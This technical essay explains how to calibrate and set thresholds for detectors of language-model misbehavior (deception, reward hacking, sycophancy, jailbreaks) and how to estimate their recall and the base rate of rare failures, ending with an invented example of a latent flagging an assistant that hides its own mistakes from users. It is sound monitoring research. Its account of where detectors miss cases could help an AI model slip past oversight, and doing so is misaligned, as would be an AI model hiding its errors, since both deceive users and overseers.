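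Suppose a classifier is calibrated for a base rate of 50 percent and always outputs either 90 or 10 percent. On new data, it outputs 90 percent for 18 percent of the cases. Successive estimates of the base rate fall from 50 percent to 24, 16 and 13 percent, and settle at 10 percent. At that base rate, an output of 90 percent corresponds to a probability of 50 percent.

Saerens and colleagues report that this can improve accuracy significantly. In the experiments in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), the method did better than making no adjustment and better than estimating the base rate from the classifier's known error rates. But it assumes that only the base rate has changed, not the scores within each class. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the classifier must be fully calibrated and reasonably accurate.

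### A test on AI misbehavior

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests this correction on a detector of misbehavior by language models. The detector, Jev, is a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that answers questions about a text with probabilities. It reads a model's inputs and outputs rather than its internal features, so the results apply to setting thresholds but not to latents. The study covers 44 benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy. The calibration results come from the 31 benchmarks where Jev answered a standard yes-or-no question.

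Jev's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies when all the benchmarks were pooled. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the two, was 0.047. Within a typical benchmark it was 0.168, while a perfectly calibrated detector would have an error of about 0.074 from chance alone in samples of that size. The pooled error was lower because Jev's average probability was too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, and these errors cancelled out. On tests of social bias, for example, its average probability was 35 percent, but about 90 percent of the cases were positive.

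The table shows the median F1 across the 31 benchmarks for different ways of setting the threshold.

| Threshold | Median F1 |
|---|---|
| 50 percent, no correction | 0.706 |
| 50 percent after the Saerens correction, starting from a base rate of 50 percent | 0.571 |
| 50 percent after the Saerens correction, starting from 34 percent | 0.690 |
| Chosen using ten labeled cases | 0.793 |
| Best possible in hindsight | 0.849 |

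The correction made F1 worse from both starting points, although Jev ranked the cases well, with a median AUC of 0.886. A likely reason is that the benchmarks differed in more than their base rates. Each has its own definition of failure, so the scores of positive cases differ too.

Fitting the threshold on ten labeled cases helped overall, but most of the gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels, especially four where Jev ranked cases well but gave low probabilities. On the eight benchmarks with validated labels, it lowered F1 by 0.025. About 36 percent of the cases were positive, so these results don't show how the method performs on rare events. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one in 1,000 random samples of ten would contain a positive case.

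F1 depends heavily on the base rate, π. Flagging every case gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). On one benchmark where 82 percent of the cases were positive, this was 0.901, and none of the ways Guo and colleagues used Jev scored that high at a threshold of 50 percent. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, flagging every case would give an F1 of 0.0002.

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested the correction on Jev in conditions closer to the correction's assumptions, by resampling labeled data so that only the class frequencies changed. The correction reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated. It had no significant effect on the other three datasets. Recalibrating with labeled data reduced the error much more.

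### How many true cases does it take to check recall?

If a detector catches all of n true cases, the highest miss rate consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. Catching 300 out of 300 therefore shows only that the miss rate is probably below 1 percent. With three misses in 300, the limit rises to about 2.6 percent. Measuring a recall of 95 percent to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 true cases.

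Finding those cases takes the most work. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample needs about three million responses to contain 300 positives. Reading only the flagged responses takes much less work, but it can't uncover any positives the detector missed.

When positives are rare, checking a sample of unflagged responses gives only a loose lower bound on recall. The detector with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate leaves about 990,000 of a million responses unflagged, and five of them are deceptive. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged responses and find no deceptive ones, the same formula gives an upper bound of 3 deceptive responses per 10,000, or about 297 in all. The true recall could then be as low as 95/(95 + 297), or 24 percent. Sampling mostly from just below the threshold is more efficient if the misses are there. But misses can score near zero if the feature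 has no latent or its latent has been absorbed into another.

Researchers can instead write or stage positive cases, which makes it easy to collect 300. The result then applies only to cases of that kind, which can be a serious limitation, as with the detector that flagged 2 percent of spontaneous lies.

The formula also requires the cases to be independent. Suppose 300 lies come from 30 scenarios, ten from each, and scores within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 lies then provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. If the detector catches all 300, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 5 percent instead of 1 percent.

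Guo and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared Jev with another judge on 1,360 responses to only 39 prompts. They measured how much better Jev's best question agreed with human labels than the other judge did. The 95 percent interval for this advantage was 0.008 to 0.096 when they treated every response as independent, but it widened to include zero (−0.024 to 0.090) when they treated each prompt as one unit.

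### Estimating how common the feature is

A detector flags true cases at a rate R and other cases at a rate F, so the share of all cases it flags is Rπ + F(1 − π). Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

π = (flag rate − F) / (R − F)

Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, used this formula to estimate what share of the reference answers are wrong in BIRD, a benchmark of database questions. Their detector flagged 37.2 percent of the answers. On 200 answers they had checked by hand, the detector had a recall of 86 percent and a false positive rate of 9 percent. The formula gives an estimate of (0.372 − 0.09)/(0.86 − 0.09), so about 37 percent of the answers are wrong, with a 95 percent interval from 30 to 43 percent.

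When a feature is rare, a small error in the false positive rate, F, can make the estimated base rate badly wrong. With a recall of 95 percent, an F of 1 percent and a base rate of 0.01 percent, the detector flags 1.0094 percent of responses. If the team measures F on 10,000 honest responses, its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 percent. Using the lower end gives an estimated base rate of 0.22 percent, which is 22 times too high, and using the upper end gives −0.20 percent. Even if the team knew F exactly, the number of false alarms in a million responses would vary by chance by about 195 in either direction, which is more than the 95 true cases the detector would find.

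A higher threshold can make an estimate of how common a feature is less sensitive to errors in the assumed false positive rate, F. Suppose it lowers recall to 60 percent and F to 1 in 100,000, so that the detector flags 60 true cases and 10 false ones per million. If the team assumes F is twice its real value, the estimate falls only from 100 to 83 cases per million. The best threshold for estimating how common a feature is can therefore be much higher than the best one for detecting it.

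Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimated how often users would succeed in jailbreaking a language model if only a small share of them tried. The attacks targeted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a separate safety model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the responses. The detector read the safety model's activations and scored each response along a single direction. The estimate was

π = flag rate × precision / recall

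This is exact if the team measures precision at the base rate where it will use the formula. But precision depends on the base rate, so a value measured on other data is safe only if almost no harmless responses pass the threshold. Wang and colleagues calculate the relative error when some do:

((1 − η)/η) × (share of harmless cases flagged / share of attack cases flagged)

where η is the share of users who are attackers. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the first factor is about 1,000. A detector that flags 10 percent of attack cases and only 0.01 percent of harmless ones would still give an estimate twice as high as it should be.

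The best scoring direction gave estimates within 2.6 percent of the reference values on average, for attacker shares of 1 in 1,000 or more. The reference values were uncertain by about 28 percent and came from multiplying the success rate of simulated attacks by η, not from real traffic. When the team applied the detector to a different style of attack, the direction and threshold still worked, but the old precision and recall values made the estimate about 42 percent too low. Measuring precision and recall again on the new attacks reduced the error to 2.9 percent.

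Across six ways of scoring responses, AUC had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the accuracy of the frequency estimates. A measure that gives more weight to where the scores of harmless responses fall had a correlation of 0.83, although six methods are too few to be confident in the difference.

SCARCE also reduces the number of samples needed. Estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10 percent takes around ten million random samples. Subset simulation takes about 100,000. It breaks the event into five steps, each with a probability of about one in ten, and generates new cases from those that pass each step. But subset simulation only estimates how often the score is high, so the team still needs labeled cases to measure precision and recall.

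### Can a second detector reveal the misses?

Running a second detector on the same responses lets reviewers estimate how many true cases were missed without labeling any unflagged responses. Occupancy models similarly estimate misses from repeated visits to the same site. Suppose reviewers check everything that two detectors flag and confirm 60 true cases from detector A and 50 from detector B, including 40 that both found. Detector A found 40 of B's 50 cases, which suggests that its recall is 80 percent. The estimated total is then 60/0.8, or 75 cases. The detectors found 70 distinct cases between them, so both missed an estimated five.

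This works only if the two detectors miss cases independently. If there are another 75 lies that neither detector can recognize, detector A's real recall is 40 percent, but the counts stay the same. Two latents from one SAE, or two probes trained on the same instructed lies, are likely to miss the same kinds of lies. A probe on activations and a detector that reads text would be a better pair.

Zhou and colleagues estimated the accuracy of 44 simple tests from their pattern of agreement, without correct labels. The average correlation was 0.57 between tests based on the same kind of evidence and 0.08 between tests based on different kinds. But errors were common in their data, making up more than a third of it. For a feature with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, two independent detectors that each have a 1 percent false positive rate would both wrongly flag about 100 responses in a million, as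 many as there are true cases. To separate the true cases from the false ones, someone would have to check the responses both detectors flagged, or a third independent detector would have to agree.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has a latent that seems to fire when an assistant hides its own mistakes from the user. The team scores each reply by the latent's highest pre-activation on any token, so replies below the gate's threshold still get different scores. The numbers in this example are invented.

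The team collects 200 replies that hide a mistake, each from a different scenario, and a random sample of 200,000 ordinary replies. Reviewers read the 122 ordinary replies that score above 4.5 and find that ten of them hide a mistake. The team treats all the other ordinary replies as negatives. A few replies scoring below 4.5 may also hide a mistake, but they rank too low to affect the threshold.

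The team can accept at most one false alarm per 10,000 replies. With 200,000 cases, the Neyman–Pearson rule above gives k = 13, so the threshold is the 13th-highest negative score, 5.2. In the random sample, twelve negatives and eight of the ten positives score above it. Of the 200 collected positives, 120 score above it, so recall is 60 percent. The estimated base rate is therefore 8/(0.6 × 200,000), or about 1 in 15,000.

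With this base rate, the team can calculate a presence probability for each range of scores.

| Score | Collected positives | Negatives in the random sample | Presence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | 70 | 2 | 70% |
| 5.2 to 6 | 50 | 10 | 25% |
| 4.5 to 5.2 | 30 | 100 | 2% |
| Below 4.5 | 50 | About 199,900 | 0.002% |

In the top row, 35 percent of positives and 0.001 percent of negatives score above 6, so the likelihood ratio is 35,000. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 15,000 gives odds of about 2.3 to 1, or a 70 percent chance that an example scoring above 6 is positive.

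We can also use these probabilities to set the threshold under the other rules. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, flagging is worthwhile when the probability of a positive is above 4.8 percent, so the threshold stays at 5.2. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold falls to 4.5, which raises recall to 75 percent and false alarms from 60 to 560 per million. A team that wants at most 30 percent of its flags to be wrong would raise the threshold to 6 and find only 35 percent of the positives.

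At 5.2, the team can report these results, with 95 percent intervals:

- recall of 60 percent (53 to 67 percent);
- a false positive rate of 0.006 percent, with 95 percent confidence that it is below 0.01 percent;
- precision of 40 percent (19 to 64 percent), from 8 correct flags out of 20;
- a base rate of 1 in 15,000 (1 in 35,000 to 1 in 7,600), if recall is 60 percent.

In a million replies, the team should expect about 40 correct flags, 60 false alarms and 27 misses. A second random sample would check precision better, since the team also used the first to set the threshold.

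The intervals cover only sampling error, and the largest uncertainty is whether the 200 collected replies resemble the hidden mistakes that occur in ordinary use. In both the collected set and the random sample, 80 percent of the positives that score above 4.5 also score above 5.2. This is only a partial check, because the random sample has just ten such positives and the comparison can't detect differences among positives that score below 4.5. If the latent's real recall on ordinary replies were 20 percent, the same eight detections would imply a base rate of 1 in 5,000, and the team would miss about 160 cases per million instead of 27.
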